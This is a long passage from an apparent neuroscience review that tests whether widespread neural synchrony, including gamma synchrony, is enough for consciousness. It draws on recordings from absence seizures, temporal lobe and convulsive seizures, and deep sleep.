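Meyer and colleagues suggest that the EEG in their mice came from synchronized changes in membrane voltage too small to make the cells fire. This is plausible because the EEG mainly reflects input currents. Thousands of cells can receive input at once while only a few fire, and a different few may fire each time. Crunelli and colleagues still find the result surprising, because it leaves the origin of the EEG spikes in the visual cortex unexplained. If the local cells are not firing together, either the synchronized input must come from other parts of the brain or the electrodes must be picking up currents from elsewhere.

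Cells can also fire together without a clear rhythm in the EEG, so an unremarkable EEG doesn't prove that they are asynchronous. Dulko and colleagues saw thalamic cells firing together hundreds of milliseconds before a seizure, when neither the local field potential nor the recording from the cortical surface showed a clear rhythm.

Much of the support for the belief that all cells fire together in an absence seizure comes from studies of anaesthetized animals. In these animals, most types of cell in the network fire strongly on every cycle, though many relay cells stay silent. Crunelli and colleagues report that in awake animals, the cortex and thalamus still fire a clear volley on each cycle, but individual cells take part irregularly. A cell may be nearly silent in one seizure and very active in the next. Meyer and colleagues followed three mice over several days and found a 44 per cent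 chance that a cell would change category between two recordings, for example from being less active during seizures to showing no change.

### What recordings from people add

In people, the evidence for synchrony at about three cycles a second is strong but coarse. *Seminar in Epileptology* gives the slow wave of a typical absence an amplitude of 200 to 300 microvolts on the scalp, several times that of ordinary waking activity. Waves this large indicate that input currents are aligned locally. The discharge also appears on both sides of the head at once, which suggests alignment over long distances.

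The waves are usually largest over the front of the head near the midline, according to Blumenfeld, so some of the similarity between the two sides may arise because electrodes on both sides pick up the same source. This probably does not explain all of it, because electrodes inside the skulls of rodents also record the discharge in both hemispheres.

Brain imaging suggests that synchrony between regions rises in some networks and falls in others. Crunelli and colleagues describe a study of people with generalized spike-wave discharges, only a few of whom had childhood absence epilepsy. The researchers used functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen, to measure how consistently these changes kept the same timing in different regions. In a network of frontal and parietal areas, synchrony began to rise about ten seconds before the discharge and was still high twenty seconds after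 it ended. In a network at the back of the brain that includes the visual areas, synchrony began to fall at least a minute before the discharge.

The fall at the back of the brain resembles the result from mouse visual cortex, and Crunelli and colleagues suggest a connection. But blood oxygen changes over seconds, too slowly for these measurements to resolve the three-per-second rhythm, let alone the gamma band. They therefore cannot show whether the same neurons became less synchronous in both studies.

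### What "hypersynchronous" can mean here

An absence seizure is hypersynchronous in a limited sense. At the frequency of the discharge, input currents over large parts of the cortex are more closely aligned than in waking. In mice, spikes in the thalamus and many other structures also occur within 25 to 50 milliseconds of each other more often during seizures than between them. Dulko and colleagues made this comparison in the same animals with the same electrodes, so their result is the best support absence seizures give to premise 2. It doesn't follow that most neurons fire on each cycle, or that any two of them fire within a few milliseconds of each other.

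These recordings also do not establish hypersynchrony in the gamma band, which Crick and Koch's theory requires. A 25-millisecond bin covers a complete cycle at 40 cycles a second, so two cells firing at opposite points of that cycle, 12.5 milliseconds apart, would still land in the same bin about half the time.

EEG measures of gamma synchrony can also be misleading. A sharp deflection contains high frequencies even when no cell is oscillating at them, just as a click contains high-pitched sound. If EEG spikes reach two electrodes together, the gamma-filtered signals can therefore have a high phase-locking value without any gamma oscillation. A convincing test would compare the fine timing of neuronal spikes during seizures and waking, after removing the coincidences expected from the slow rhythm alone.

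If patients really have no experience during absence seizures, the seizures are therefore good evidence against the claim that widespread synchrony is enough for consciousness, whatever its frequency, but not yet against the narrower claim that widespread gamma synchrony is enough.

### Reduced firing as a rival explanation

People may lose awareness in absence seizures because their cortex is less active, and synchrony may have little to do with it. In rats studied by McCafferty and colleagues, firing fell during seizures by about 22 per cent in the cortex and 31 per cent in the thalamus. Functional MRI in children also mostly shows reduced cortical signals during absences, and the changes are larger when behaviour is more impaired.

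The thalamic signal usually rises, but a rise in a child's signal does not show that thalamic cells are firing more. In the awake rats, the signal rose by about half a per cent although these cells fired less. McCafferty and colleagues suggest that the extra signal may come from the energy used by inhibitory inputs.

The newest recordings give weaker support for reduced firing. Sere and colleagues found that cells fired an average of 6.61 spikes a second between seizures and 6.80 during them, with 42 per cent of cells firing more during seizures and 33 per cent firing less. Cells that fired fastest between seizures also tended to fire fastest during them. Dulko and colleagues found small decreases in most structures and increases in a few, but none of the average changes was significant by their criterion. Both studies included the stargazer strain, in which Meyer and colleagues had seen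 widespread suppression of the visual cortex. Reduced firing may therefore be common in some areas but not a general feature of the seizure.

The timing of the fall in cortical firing is also hard to interpret. In the rats, firing began to decline more than a minute before the seizure, and licking for occasional rewards fell almost to zero over the last 40 seconds before it. The rats may have been getting drowsy, which makes absence seizures more likely. If so, part of the fall in firing comes from drowsiness and may not explain how the seizure itself affects awareness.

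Reduced firing and increased synchrony are also hard to separate, because the same inhibition can cause both. When reticular cells silence the relay cells during the wave, the relay cells fire less overall and only in a short period around the EEG spike. To find out which change matters, an experimenter would have to restore normal firing rates without disturbing the rhythm, or disrupt the rhythm without changing the rates, and then test whether the animal responds. It would be easier to compare the firing of different groups of cells in seizures that abolish responses and in the few that spare them, but McCafferty and colleagues leave this to future work.

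*Behavioral unresponsiveness and impaired auditory event-related potentials in the anterior insula* reports that during seizures in rats, a higher cortical area stopped responding to a tone while the primary auditory cortex could still respond. A uniform loss of activity would not easily explain this difference.

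## Synchrony and loss of awareness in temporal lobe and convulsive seizures

Seizures that begin in the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, test the argument better than absence seizures do, because the same patient may stay aware during one seizure and lose awareness during the next. Researchers can compare the two at the same electrodes and see whether greater synchrony accompanies greater loss of awareness. Many of these patients are candidates for surgery, and their doctors place electrodes deep in the brain to find where the seizures start. These recordings are much more detailed than the scalp EEG of a child with absence seizures.

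El Youssef, Jegou and colleagues (2022) write in *Consciousness alteration in focal epilepsy is related to loss of signal complexity* that seizures alter consciousness in 60 to 80 per cent of patients with temporal lobe epilepsy. One of their own patients had one seizure that left awareness intact and another that severely impaired it.

Neurologists call a seizure focal if it begins in one part of the brain. Older papers use "simple partial" for focal seizures that spare awareness and "complex partial" for those that impair it. A focal seizure can spread to both hemispheres and become convulsive (tonic-clonic), with the body stiffening and then jerking.

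### Thalamocortical synchrony and the degree of loss

The most influential study is by Arthuis, Valton and colleagues (2009), *Impaired consciousness during temporal lobe seizures is related to increased long-distance cortical–subcortical synchronization*. They recorded from depth electrodes in 12 patients with temporal lobe epilepsy and analyzed 35 of 99 seizures. They scored each seizure from 0 (intact awareness) to 9 (complete loss).

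An examiner using the scale notes whether the patient responds, pays visual attention, behaves appropriately and knows that she is having a seizure, and whether she remembers it afterwards (Dheer, Pati and colleagues, 2018, *Ictal and Post Ictal Impaired Consciousness due to Enhanced Mutual Information*). The score therefore mixes responsiveness and memory with consciousness.

Arthuis and colleagues measured synchrony with the nonlinear correlation coefficient h². To compute it, a researcher fits a curve that predicts the signal in region B from the signal in region A, and then works out how much of B's variation the curve explains:

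h² = 1 − (variance of B that the curve leaves unexplained) / (total variance of B)

The researcher repeats this with B shifted by various delays and keeps the highest value. The result is 0 if A doesn't help predict B, and 1 if A predicts B perfectly. Suppose B's voltage is always the square of A's, and A swings equally far above and below zero. The ordinary correlation between them is 0, but h² from A to B is 1. In the other direction h² is 0, because each value of B could come from a positive or a negative value of A. Unlike the phase-locking value, h² depends on the size of the swings as well as their timing.

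In seizures that impaired awareness, synchrony increased between distant regions, including the thalamus and the parietal cortex. The more synchronous the thalamus and cortex were, the higher the patient's score for loss of awareness. Arthuis and colleagues suggested that excessive synchrony overloads the structures that process conscious information, so they can no longer handle input.

This is good evidence that more synchrony of this kind does not bring more awareness, and it comes from comparing individual seizures, as premise 3 requires. But the sample was small. Each patient contributed about three seizures on average, and seizures from one patient tend to resemble each other, so the 35 seizures amount to fewer than 35 independent observations. Also, h² is not specific to any frequency. If both signals contain large slow waves, these can dominate the result, and a high value is then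 weak evidence of gamma synchrony.

The same group found a similar pattern in seizures that begin in the parietal lobe. *Alteration of global workspace during loss of consciousness* covers 29 seizures in ten patients, with synchrony measured between six brain regions. The 17 seizures that caused maximal loss of awareness had the highest h² values. The relation between h² and the score was nonlinear, which the researchers took as a sign of a threshold. In frontal lobe seizures, the scores also rose with synchrony in the prefrontal and parietal cortex, but not in the premotor cortex.

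### Synchrony may fall at the start and rise at the end

Synchrony does not always rise when a focal seizure begins. *Synchronization Implies Seizure or Seizure Implies Synchronization?* (Majumdar, Prasad and Verma, 2013) reviews earlier recordings in which synchrony fell before the onset, or fell during the seizure at the electrodes where it started. Single cells near the focus have also fired in varied patterns early in a seizure and become more uniform only towards its end.

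Majumdar and colleagues examined 87 focal seizures in 21 patients with drug-resistant epilepsy. They measured phase synchrony at 30 to 40 Hz between each pair of three electrodes at the seizure focus, and counted a late rise if the peak in the second half of a seizure was at least 25 per cent higher than the peak in the first half. They describe late synchrony as the majority pattern, but when this measure was averaged over the three pairs, only 39 of the 87 seizures (45 per cent) showed it.

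The results also depend on where the electrodes are. Dheer and colleagues, an overlapping group, studied 23 seizures in 11 patients using mutual information, which measures how much one signal reduces uncertainty about another. In 77 per cent of the complex partial seizures, mutual information in the beta band (roughly 12 to 30 cycles a second) and the gamma band was higher at the seizure's starting point towards the end than in the first half. At the electrodes least involved in the seizure, it was higher at the beginning or in the middle. Arthuis and colleagues, by contrast, looked for synchrony between distant regions, which could rise while activity at neighbouring electrodes at the focus becomes less synchronised.

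Dheer and colleagues attribute impaired consciousness to the high synchrony late in the seizure and after it. Their data cannot show this. They list only one of the 23 seizures as simple partial, so they had almost no seizures with preserved awareness to compare with the rest.

Dheer and colleagues note that impairment of awareness is usually deepest late in a seizure and can last for minutes afterwards. If synchrony also builds up late, the two could be linked merely because both increase as a seizure progresses.

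Synchrony may even help to stop the seizure. In *Does the Thalamo-Cortical Synchrony Play a Role in Seizure Termination?*, Evangelista, Bénar and colleagues (2015) investigated this idea in 22 temporal lobe seizures. A later review, *The role of the thalamus in focal human epilepsy*, describes recordings in which thalamic synchrony was higher at the end of a seizure than at its onset, and seizures with a larger rise in synchrony across the brain were shorter. To connect synchrony with awareness, researchers therefore need to measure it around the moment when the patient stops responding and compare it with the same moment in seizures that spare awareness.

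### An upper as well as a lower limit

Bartolomei and Naccache (2011), in *The Global Workspace (GW) Theory of Consciousness and Epilepsy*, interpret the results from temporal lobe seizures as support for a revised workspace theory. The original theory already implied a lower limit on synchrony, since distant areas have to coordinate their activity before information can reach all of them. They add an upper limit, suggesting that excessive synchrony leaves the network too undifferentiated to represent anything in particular.

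The evidence for the lower limit comes from different experiments. Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009), in *Converging intracranial markers of conscious access*, recorded from electrodes inside people's brains while they looked at words, some of which were masked to prevent conscious perception. Consciously processed words produced more long-distance phase synchrony in the beta band, along with stronger gamma activity and more sustained voltage changes. Combining this result with the seizure studies cannot show how wide the permitted range is, because the increase in phase synchrony accompanied a single word, whereas the h² values describe whole seizures, and the two measures have no common scale.

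If there is an upper limit, premise 1 is false. Bartolomei and Naccache explain the limit by a loss of differentiation, so their theory implies that a brain with moderate synchrony but too few distinct states would also be unconscious.

El Youssef and colleagues, including Bartolomei and Naccache, tested whether signals become simpler when patients lose awareness. They measured permutation entropy, which depends on the order of neighbouring values in a signal. Three successive values can occur in six orders, such as rising throughout or falling and then rising. The entropy is 1 if all six are equally common and 0 if only one occurs.

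El Youssef and colleagues analysed 36 temporal lobe seizures in 16 patients. Entropy barely changed in the nine seizures that spared awareness and fell most in the 20 that profoundly impaired it. A threshold of a 0.135 fall in entropy separated these two groups perfectly, but the researchers chose it using the same seizures and say it needs checking on others. The seven seizures with moderate impairment were on both sides of the threshold.

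Permutation entropy describes each electrode separately, so it can fall without any change in the timing between regions, and a fall does not show that synchrony simplified the signals. Slow waves also reduce it. When a smooth, slow wave is sampled many times a second, most sets of three consecutive values either rise throughout or fall throughout. If those were the only two orders and they were equally common, the entropy would be about 0.39. Lower entropy would therefore also be expected if the cortex fell into slow waves for a reason unrelated to excessive synchrony between regions.

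### The network inhibition hypothesis

Blumenfeld and Dario Englot asked in 2009 why temporal lobe seizures impair consciousness. Disrupting the inner temporal lobe should interfere with memory, but it is not obvious why it should also stop a patient from responding to the people around her. Their answer, the network inhibition hypothesis, is that the seizure shuts down the systems that keep the rest of the cortex awake.

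*Lateral septal inhibition of nucleus basalis through direct and indirect pathways*, a recent paper from the same laboratory, gives the current version. Seizure activity spreads from the hippocampus, deep in the temporal lobe, to inhibitory regions below the cortex, which suppress the arousal systems directly. The seizure also reduces the excitation these systems normally receive. With less input from the arousal systems, the frontal and parietal cortex falls into slow waves, although the seizure has not spread there.

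*Ictal neocortical slowing in temporal lobe epilepsy* reports on 31 temporal lobe seizures from 11 patients. Large, irregular slow waves appeared over the frontal cortex on both sides and the parietal cortex on the side where the seizure began, while the temporal lobe on that side showed fast seizure activity.

Englot, Yang and colleagues (2010), in *Impaired consciousness in temporal lobe seizures*, then tested whether the slow waves accompany lost awareness. They analysed 63 seizures in 26 patients, and judged responsiveness from video without knowing what the electrodes had recorded. Slow activity at one to two cycles a second was stronger in the frontal and parietal cortex of both hemispheres when responsiveness was impaired. Seizures that impaired responsiveness also spread more to both temporal lobes, and the fast activity there correlated with the slow waves elsewhere. This correlation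 fits the idea that temporal lobe activity slows the rest of the cortex, but cannot establish it.

Animal experiments support the link through the arousal systems. *Slow and fast cortical cholinergic arousal is reduced in a mouse model* reports that acetylcholine arousal signals in the cortex weakened during focal seizures with impaired consciousness. *Decreased cholinergic neuronal firing in a mouse model of temporal lobe seizures* reports that the cells supplying acetylcholine also fired less. In earlier recordings from rats, cortical cells alternated between up and down states during the slow waves, much as they do in deep sleep.

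It is less clear that the slow waves abolish experience. Gorska-Klimowska, Grobbelaar and colleagues (2024), in *Different Signatures of Loss of Consciousness During Focal Seizures and Natural Sleep*, compared 34 seizures that impaired awareness with 23 that spared it and 18 periods of sleep. At the junction of the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes, slow activity increased about as much in the seizures that impaired awareness as in deep sleep, but in several frontal areas it increased less than in sleep. Slow activity at the junction also increased in the seizures that spared awareness, by more than in sleep, so slow waves there are not enough to remove awareness.

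The frontal waves may reflect a loss of responsiveness more than a loss of experience. *Neural signatures of unresponsiveness vs unconsciousness during epileptic seizures* compared recordings with 15 reports that seven patients gave within half an hour of a seizure and identified increased frontal slow activity as a sign of unresponsiveness.

Excess synchrony and network inhibition may be compatible explanations. A large slow wave is a sign of synchronized input currents, and if the same wave reaches the thalamus and the parietal cortex, h² between them will rise. Part of the synchrony that Arthuis and colleagues measured could therefore be the slowing that Blumenfeld's group describes. Slowing would not account for all the findings, because El Youssef and colleagues cite studies that also link changes in consciousness to excessive synchrony in the beta and gamma range.

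### Gamma synchrony after a convulsion

In *Intracranial EEG power spectra and phase synchrony during consciousness and unconsciousness*, Pockett and Holmes (2009) used grids of electrodes inside the skulls of people with epilepsy to compare waking with the period of unconsciousness immediately after a generalized convulsive seizure. Phase synchrony in both the beta and gamma bands was more widespread when the patients were unconscious.

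During waking, signal power fell as frequency rose. After the seizure, in two of three subjects, power above about five cycles a second was spread evenly across frequencies, and gamma power was higher than during waking. Pockett and Holmes concluded that neither gamma activity nor phase synchrony is by itself a neural correlate of consciousness.

The recordings from absence seizures left open whether a brain can have widespread gamma synchrony without consciousness. This experiment suggests that it can, so it counts against gamma theories much more directly than three-per-second waves do. It does not quite test Crick and Koch's proposal, because grid electrodes cannot pick out the cells that respond to one object.

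Three subjects, though, are a very weak basis for a general conclusion. An even spread of power across frequencies is also typical of electrical noise. If noise from a shared reference electrode entered every channel, it could both raise gamma power and make the channels look synchronous. A larger study would need to exclude this.

The recordings also come from after the seizure, when the brain is recovering from extreme activity, so they do not refute the weaker claim that gamma synchrony is sufficient for consciousness in an otherwise normal brain.

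The cortex is active during a convulsion. *Distinct signatures of loss of consciousness in focal impaired awareness versus tonic-clonic* (Juan, Górska and colleagues, 2023) compared 129 focal seizures that impaired awareness with 50 that became convulsive, in 41 patients. Patients whose seizures would become convulsive lost consciousness more deeply even before the seizure spread. At that stage, slow waves decreased, while activity above the usual gamma frequencies increased in the temporal, parietal and occipital cortex. When the convulsion began, this fast activity rose throughout the brain. In three of the seizures, fine electrodes also recorded a sustained increase in firing far from where the seizure began. Boly and colleagues note that frontal and parietal metabolism also rises in the stiffening phase of a convulsion.

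Therefore, neither a general drop in cortical activity nor frontal and parietal slow waves can explain every loss of consciousness in seizures. They may explain it in many focal seizures, while convulsive seizures abolish consciousness in some other way.

In *Asynchronous ictal dynamics within the cerebral cortex during secondarily generalized seizures*, Gorska, Juan and colleagues (2020) report evidence from largely the same recordings against an obvious candidate explanation, excess synchrony. They measured when each electrode's signal crossed a threshold marking the arrival of seizure activity. In convulsive seizures, 23 per cent of channels crossed it more than a second apart, compared with 12 per cent in focal seizures. The peaks of slow-wave activity also tended to be further apart in convulsive seizures.

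These figures measure when regions join the seizure, on a scale of seconds. Two regions that join two seconds apart can still oscillate in step afterwards, whether at three cycles a second or at 40. Gorska and colleagues have good evidence that convulsive seizures do not take over the whole cortex at once, but their measures cannot show whether phase synchrony was high once the regions had joined.

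### Separating cause from accompaniment

The argument against sufficiency does not depend on what causes the loss of consciousness, but Bartolomei and Naccache's claim that there is an upper limit on the synchrony compatible with consciousness holds only if synchrony itself causes the loss.

Seizures with excess synchrony but no slow waves, or the reverse, would help to show which of the two causes loss of awareness. If excess synchrony is responsible, patients should lose awareness when thalamocortical synchrony is high, even if the frontal and parietal cortex shows no slow waves. If the slow waves are responsible, patients should lose awareness when those waves are large, even if synchrony in the beta and gamma bands stays at its waking level. Researchers would have to compare seizures of similar extent and duration, because a seizure that spreads further is likely to produce both more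 synchrony and more slow waves.

Intervening on the seizure would be more convincing. *Modulation of neural complexity and consciousness in temporal lobe seizures* (Bratu, El Youssef and colleagues, 2025) reports a first attempt in eight patients. Doctors induced seizures by stimulating the hippocampus. At least four hours later, they did this again at the same place, and this time also stimulated the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, 130 times a second for several seconds. In earlier work, such stimulation had reduced synchrony, especially in patients whose awareness improved.

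Awareness was better with pulvinar stimulation in five of 11 pairs of seizures, the same in five and slightly worse in one. These counts understate the effect, because in four of the five unchanged pairs the patient was fully aware without the extra stimulation and could not improve. Permutation entropy also fell less with pulvinar stimulation in most pairs, and awareness tended to improve most in the patients whose entropy was best preserved.

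However, the comparisons were not well controlled. The largest improvement, from a score of 9 to 0, was in a patient whose seizure without pulvinar stimulation followed a hippocampal current twice as strong and lasted 113 seconds instead of 32. That patient also scored 0 when doctors used the weaker current without stimulating the pulvinar. Two of the other improvements share a single comparison seizure. In the best-matched comparison, a patient's score went from 4 to 1, with the same hippocampal current both times and seizures of 65 and 67 seconds.

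Even if stimulating the pulvinar did improve awareness, it might have done so by limiting the spread of the seizure or helping to keep the cortex awake, rather than by lowering synchrony. Bratu and colleagues measured entropy, not synchrony, and they call for studies that compare the two directly. A stronger trial would use identical hippocampal currents, alternate the order of the two conditions, and measure synchrony, slow waves and seizure spread in each seizure. If awareness returned when synchrony fell while slow waves and seizure spread stayed the same, that would be good evidence for Bartolomei and Naccache's upper limit.

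## Synchrony in deep sleep

Healthy people enter deep sleep every night, so brain disease can't explain its loss of consciousness. Neuroscientists also regard deep sleep as the healthy cortex's most synchronous state. *Local Sleep Oscillations*, a review of sleep rhythms and memory, describes slow waves as the most synchronous event in the healthy brain, though "not perfectly coherent". The departures from perfect coherence are large, and they affect which synchrony theories deep sleep can refute.

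### How up and down states arise

In an up state, the membrane voltage of cortical cells is close to the level at which they fire, and many do. In a down state, the voltage drops and the cells stop firing. The slow oscillation is the alternation between these two states. Each state lasts several hundred milliseconds, according to *Functional Structure of Spontaneous Sleep Slow Oscillation Activity in Humans*.

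*Bridging Single Neuron Dynamics to Global Brain States* (Goldman, Tort-Colet and colleagues, 2019) traces the alternation to a fall in acetylcholine and other neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust how easily neurons fire. During waking, these chemicals keep many of a neuron's potassium channels closed. In deep sleep their levels fall, so more channels stay open, and others open whenever the neuron fires. Potassium leaves through the open channels and lowers the neuron's voltage.

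During an up state, cells keep one another firing, but each spike makes the next one harder to produce. Eventually the mutual excitation fails and the network enters a down state. Once the after-effects of firing wear off, a random fluctuation makes a few cells fire, and they set off the others. Cortex surgically cut off from the thalamus still produces this rhythm, so the rhythm needs no outside pacemaker, although the thalamus influences the waves in an intact brain.

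*Regional Slow Waves and Spindles in Human Sleep* (Nir, Staba and colleagues, 2011) compared slow waves with the firing of neurons in 13 epilepsy patients over a whole night. Electrodes recorded from 129 places, mostly on the inner surfaces of the brain and in and around the hippocampus, and fine wires picked up spikes from 600 single cells and small clusters. During large, widespread waves, the cells were almost silent at the negative peak of the scalp EEG and fired vigorously at the positive peak. Across all the recordings, firing fell to an average of 39 per cent of its usual sleeping rate in the silent phase and rose to 198 per cent in the active phase. Firing rates varied more during larger waves.

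Spikes were significantly locked to the local slow wave in 100 per cent of cells in the posterior cingulate cortex, but in only 12 per cent in the anterior cingulate and 41 per cent in a group of other cortical areas. These are minimum figures, because the contact that recorded the wave was about four millimetres from the cells. A cell's voltage can also follow the oscillation even if the cell fires too seldom for its spikes to show this. The common statement that virtually every cortical neuron takes part in the slow oscillation is therefore about voltage, and the neurons' spikes may be much less regular.

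### Travelling waves

Down states begin at different times in different parts of the brain. Massimini, Huber and colleagues (2004), in *The Sleep Slow Oscillation as a Traveling Wave*, used a dense array of scalp electrodes and found that each cycle of the oscillation sweeps across the head. Waves started most often near the front and moved backwards at an estimated 1.2 to 7 metres a second. At those speeds, a wave would take about 30 to 170 milliseconds to travel 20 centimetres.

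Nir and colleagues found a similar delay in the cells they recorded, with those in the inner temporal lobe reaching their quietest point 187 milliseconds after those in the frontal lobe, on average. The waves appear to spread along nerve fibres. In all nine patients they tested, the researchers could predict a slow wave in the amygdala, part of the temporal lobe, better from connected regions on the same side of the brain than from the matching regions on the other side. *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation*, a study of people without the usual bridge of fibres between the hemispheres, also supports the idea that the waves spread along fibres.

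A travelling wave can still be synchronous if its delay between regions is consistent. At 0.85 cycles a second, a delay of 187 milliseconds is about 16 per cent of a cycle, or 57 degrees. If half the waves between two regions had this delay in one direction and half in the other, the phase-locking value would fall from 1 to 0.54. Synchrony therefore falls when waves start in different places and travel in different directions.

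The same delay matters much more at higher frequencies. It spans seven and a half cycles of a 40-per-second gamma oscillation, so a variation of only 12.5 milliseconds would reverse the phase relation between two regions' gamma activity. The slow wave cannot keep gamma activity synchronized across the brain unless something else controls the timing far more precisely.

### Most slow waves are local

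Nir and colleagues also counted how many regions took part in each wave. They had electrodes in 8 to 12 regions of each patient, and counted a region as taking part if it had its own wave within 400 milliseconds. The average wave involved 27 per cent of the regions, and 85 per cent of waves involved fewer than half. Cells in one region were often silent while cells in others kept firing.

Travel time does not explain this result, since 400 milliseconds is more than twice the average delay between the frontal and temporal lobes. The detection program may have missed small waves, which is a more serious concern, so the researchers checked the spikes. At sites where the program had found no matching wave, the cells showed no clear silent period.

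The choice of regions probably lowered the average. Many electrodes were in the hippocampus and amygdala, which are in the inner temporal lobe, and this area took part in fewer waves than the prefrontal cortex. Waves may be more widespread within the cortex than the 27 per cent figure suggests.

Scalp EEG is misleading because the most widespread waves are also the largest, so the waves that stand out are the least typical. The correlation between a wave's size and the share of regions involved was 0.79. Widespread waves are more common early in the night, and in five patients the average wave involved 30 per cent of regions in early sleep and 25 per cent in late sleep. Bernardi, Siclari and colleagues (2018), in *Local and Widespread Slow Waves in Stable NREM Sleep*, also found signs of two kinds of wave in scalp recordings, some large, steep and widespread and others smaller and more confined.

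Sleep spindles, bursts of waves at 10 to 16 cycles a second, are also mostly local. In Nir and colleagues' patients, the average spindle appeared in about 46 per cent of the regions compared. Frauscher, von Ellenrieder and colleagues recorded 35 patients for *Scalp spindles are associated with widespread intracranial activity with unexpectedly low synchrony* (2015). They found that activity in this frequency range increased over much of the cortex during a scalp spindle, but with little synchrony between sites. Regions can therefore become active together at the same frequency without being synchronized.

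The evidence that sleep is more synchronous than waking is stronger for neighbouring cells. Goldman and colleagues describe studies that fitted statistical models to the spikes of many neurons at once. During waking, links between pairs of cells explained the firing patterns well. In deep sleep, cells were coupled to the activity of the whole recorded population, and inhibitory cells did much of the coordinating.

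Premise 2, that deep sleep is at least as synchronous as waking, is therefore well supported for neighbouring cells at the frequency of the slow oscillation. For distant regions, it is plausible during the large waves of early sleep but much less secure during the rest of the night.

### Gamma activity in up states

Gamma theories concern faster activity, which could be present in sleep even if the slow waves are local. Mircea Steriade and colleagues found in animals that the slow oscillation groups faster rhythms, and later animal recordings showed that gamma activity appears in up states and disappears in down states. In 2010, Michel Le Van Quyen and colleagues used very fine electrodes to record from the sleeping human cortex and found gamma bursts along with marked increases in local firing.

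In *Human Gamma Oscillations during Slow Wave Sleep* (2012), Valderrama, Crépon and colleagues summarize this earlier work and extend it to larger electrodes, at 740 sites in 20 people with epilepsy. They looked for bursts between 30 and 120 cycles a second that stood out from the background, and found them in every cortical region they examined. In eight patients, 79 per cent of sites had significantly more bursts in deep sleep than in waking or REM (rapid eye movement) sleep.

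Older studies had reported the opposite, with gamma activity highest in waking and REM sleep and lowest in deep sleep. Valderrama and colleagues point out that those studies averaged over several minutes, which hides brief bursts separated by long silences. But counting bursts is also biased, because steady gamma activity in waking may produce few bursts that stand out, even if there is more of it in total. Their result shows that gamma activity occurs in deep sleep, but not whether it is as strong as in waking.

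The bursts were also rare, averaging 1.14 per 20 seconds of non-REM sleep. Nir and colleagues recorded 37 slow waves a minute, and at that rate there was fewer than one burst for every ten waves. Most up states therefore contained no burst large enough to detect, though weaker gamma activity may accompany them.

The bursts mostly occurred when the cortex should be active. At 52 per cent of the 233 sites with enough data, they clustered around the positive phase of the scalp wave, which corresponds to the up state. At 9 per cent of sites, many of them in the temporal lobe, they clustered around the negative phase, when cortical cells should be silent. Valderrama and colleagues suggest that input from the hippocampus drives these unusual bursts, but they cannot fully rule out an effect of epilepsy.

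### Whether gamma synchrony reaches distant regions

Two sites in the sleeping cortex rarely have gamma bursts at the same time. Valderrama and colleagues calculated how often a burst at one site coincided with a burst at another in the same frequency band. The distribution they fitted to the results has an average of about 20 per cent, and bursts coincided less often the farther apart the sites were. Only 2,121 of 28,417 pairings, or about 7 per cent, had bursts that coincided more than half the time.

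The researchers tested those 2,121 pairings for phase locking and found it in 83.5 per cent of them. Most were close together. A few distant pairs were also synchronous, with phase locking as strong as that of neighbouring pairs, so long-range gamma synchrony in deep sleep is rare but apparently possible. The short-range synchrony may be partly an artefact, because large contacts ten millimetres apart can pick up some of the same current. However, other researchers found that gamma activity in cats was synchronised, with almost no delay, between sites less than five millimetres apart but not between more distant ones.

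Valderrama and colleagues did not measure phase locking in waking, so their results do not show that deep sleep lacks the long-range gamma synchrony of waking. They note that fast oscillations in waking are also mostly synchronous over short distances and for short times. The long-range gamma synchrony that Tononi and Koch describe in waking people was a brief response to a consciously seen word. A fair comparison would measure both these responses and up states with the same pairs of electrodes.

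If deep sleepers have no experience, the recordings count against the claim that gamma synchrony between neighbouring patches of cortex is enough for consciousness. Theories that require gamma synchrony over long distances are unaffected, since a defender can say that deep sleep lacks it. It is less clear whether the recordings count against Crick and Koch's theory. Some of the cells that respond to one attended object may be close neighbours, but nobody can tell from a burst in a sleeper's frontal lobe whether the cells involved represent anything.

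### Whether the down state ends consciousness

A rival explanation is that sleepers lose consciousness because their cortical cells repeatedly fall silent, and that synchrony matters only because it makes the cells fall silent together. Animal experiments give this some support. Stephen, Hotan and colleagues (2020), in *Broadband slow-wave modulation in posterior and anterior cortex tracks distinct states*, cite studies in which animals with a cut through the brainstem still had a waking EEG and followed moving objects with their eyes. The animals stopped following the objects when slow oscillations developed, which happened from time to time.

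Stephen and colleagues looked for down states in people who pressed a button in response to sounds while their dose of the anaesthetic propofol rose every 14 minutes. They correlated the slow voltage on the scalp with the strength of faster activity at each frequency from 5 to 50 cycles a second. If cells stop firing in each down state, activity at all these frequencies should weaken in the same part of the slow wave. This pattern appeared first over the back of the brain and spread to the front at higher doses. The researchers suggest that down states at the back disrupt the contents of consciousness, while those at the front prevent the person from being roused.

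In every subject, the pattern at the back of the head appeared only after the person had stopped responding. This timing is awkward for the explanation that down states end consciousness, because they should then have started by the time it was lost. Perhaps earlier down states were too small or too scattered to affect the scalp EEG, or perhaps people stopped responding while they were still having experiences. The button task cannot distinguish these possibilities.

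If most slow waves in natural sleep involve fewer than half of the regions recorded, much of the cortex is active at most moments, especially late in the night. Too little of the cortex therefore seems to be silent to explain a complete loss of consciousness, unless the silent regions are essential to consciousness at that moment.

People can also be awake while part of their cortex is in a down state. *Predicting lapses of attention with sleep-like slow waves* reports local slow waves in people performing tasks, similar in shape and distribution to those of sleep, and links them to lapses of attention. Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues also found local slow activity in focal seizures that spared awareness. A local down state may therefore disrupt one function while leaving the person conscious.

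### Regions that are out of step

The down state could instead end consciousness by interrupting communication. A region can respond normally to a signal only if it is in an up state when the signal arrives. Suppose each region spends 60 per cent of the time in up states, whether or not the regions alternate in step. If they do alternate in step, they are all active at once 60 per cent of the time. If they alternate independently, any two regions are both active 36 per cent of the time, and any five are all active only about 8 per cent of the time.

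Laura Lewis and colleagues proposed an explanation of this kind for unconsciousness under propofol in 2012. They found that slow oscillations in different parts of the cortex were out of step, and argued that this fragments communication between them. Nir and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about natural sleep, where slow waves and spindles are often out of phase in different regions. The explanation also fits experiments in which a magnetic pulse to the sleeping cortex produces only a brief, simple response.

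The usual argument treats deep sleep as a case of excessive synchrony without consciousness, but this explanation attributes the loss of consciousness to too little synchrony between distant regions. That fits the view that consciousness requires long-range synchrony, but it still counts against the view that synchrony among neighbouring cells is sufficient, because the activity of those cells still rises and falls together.

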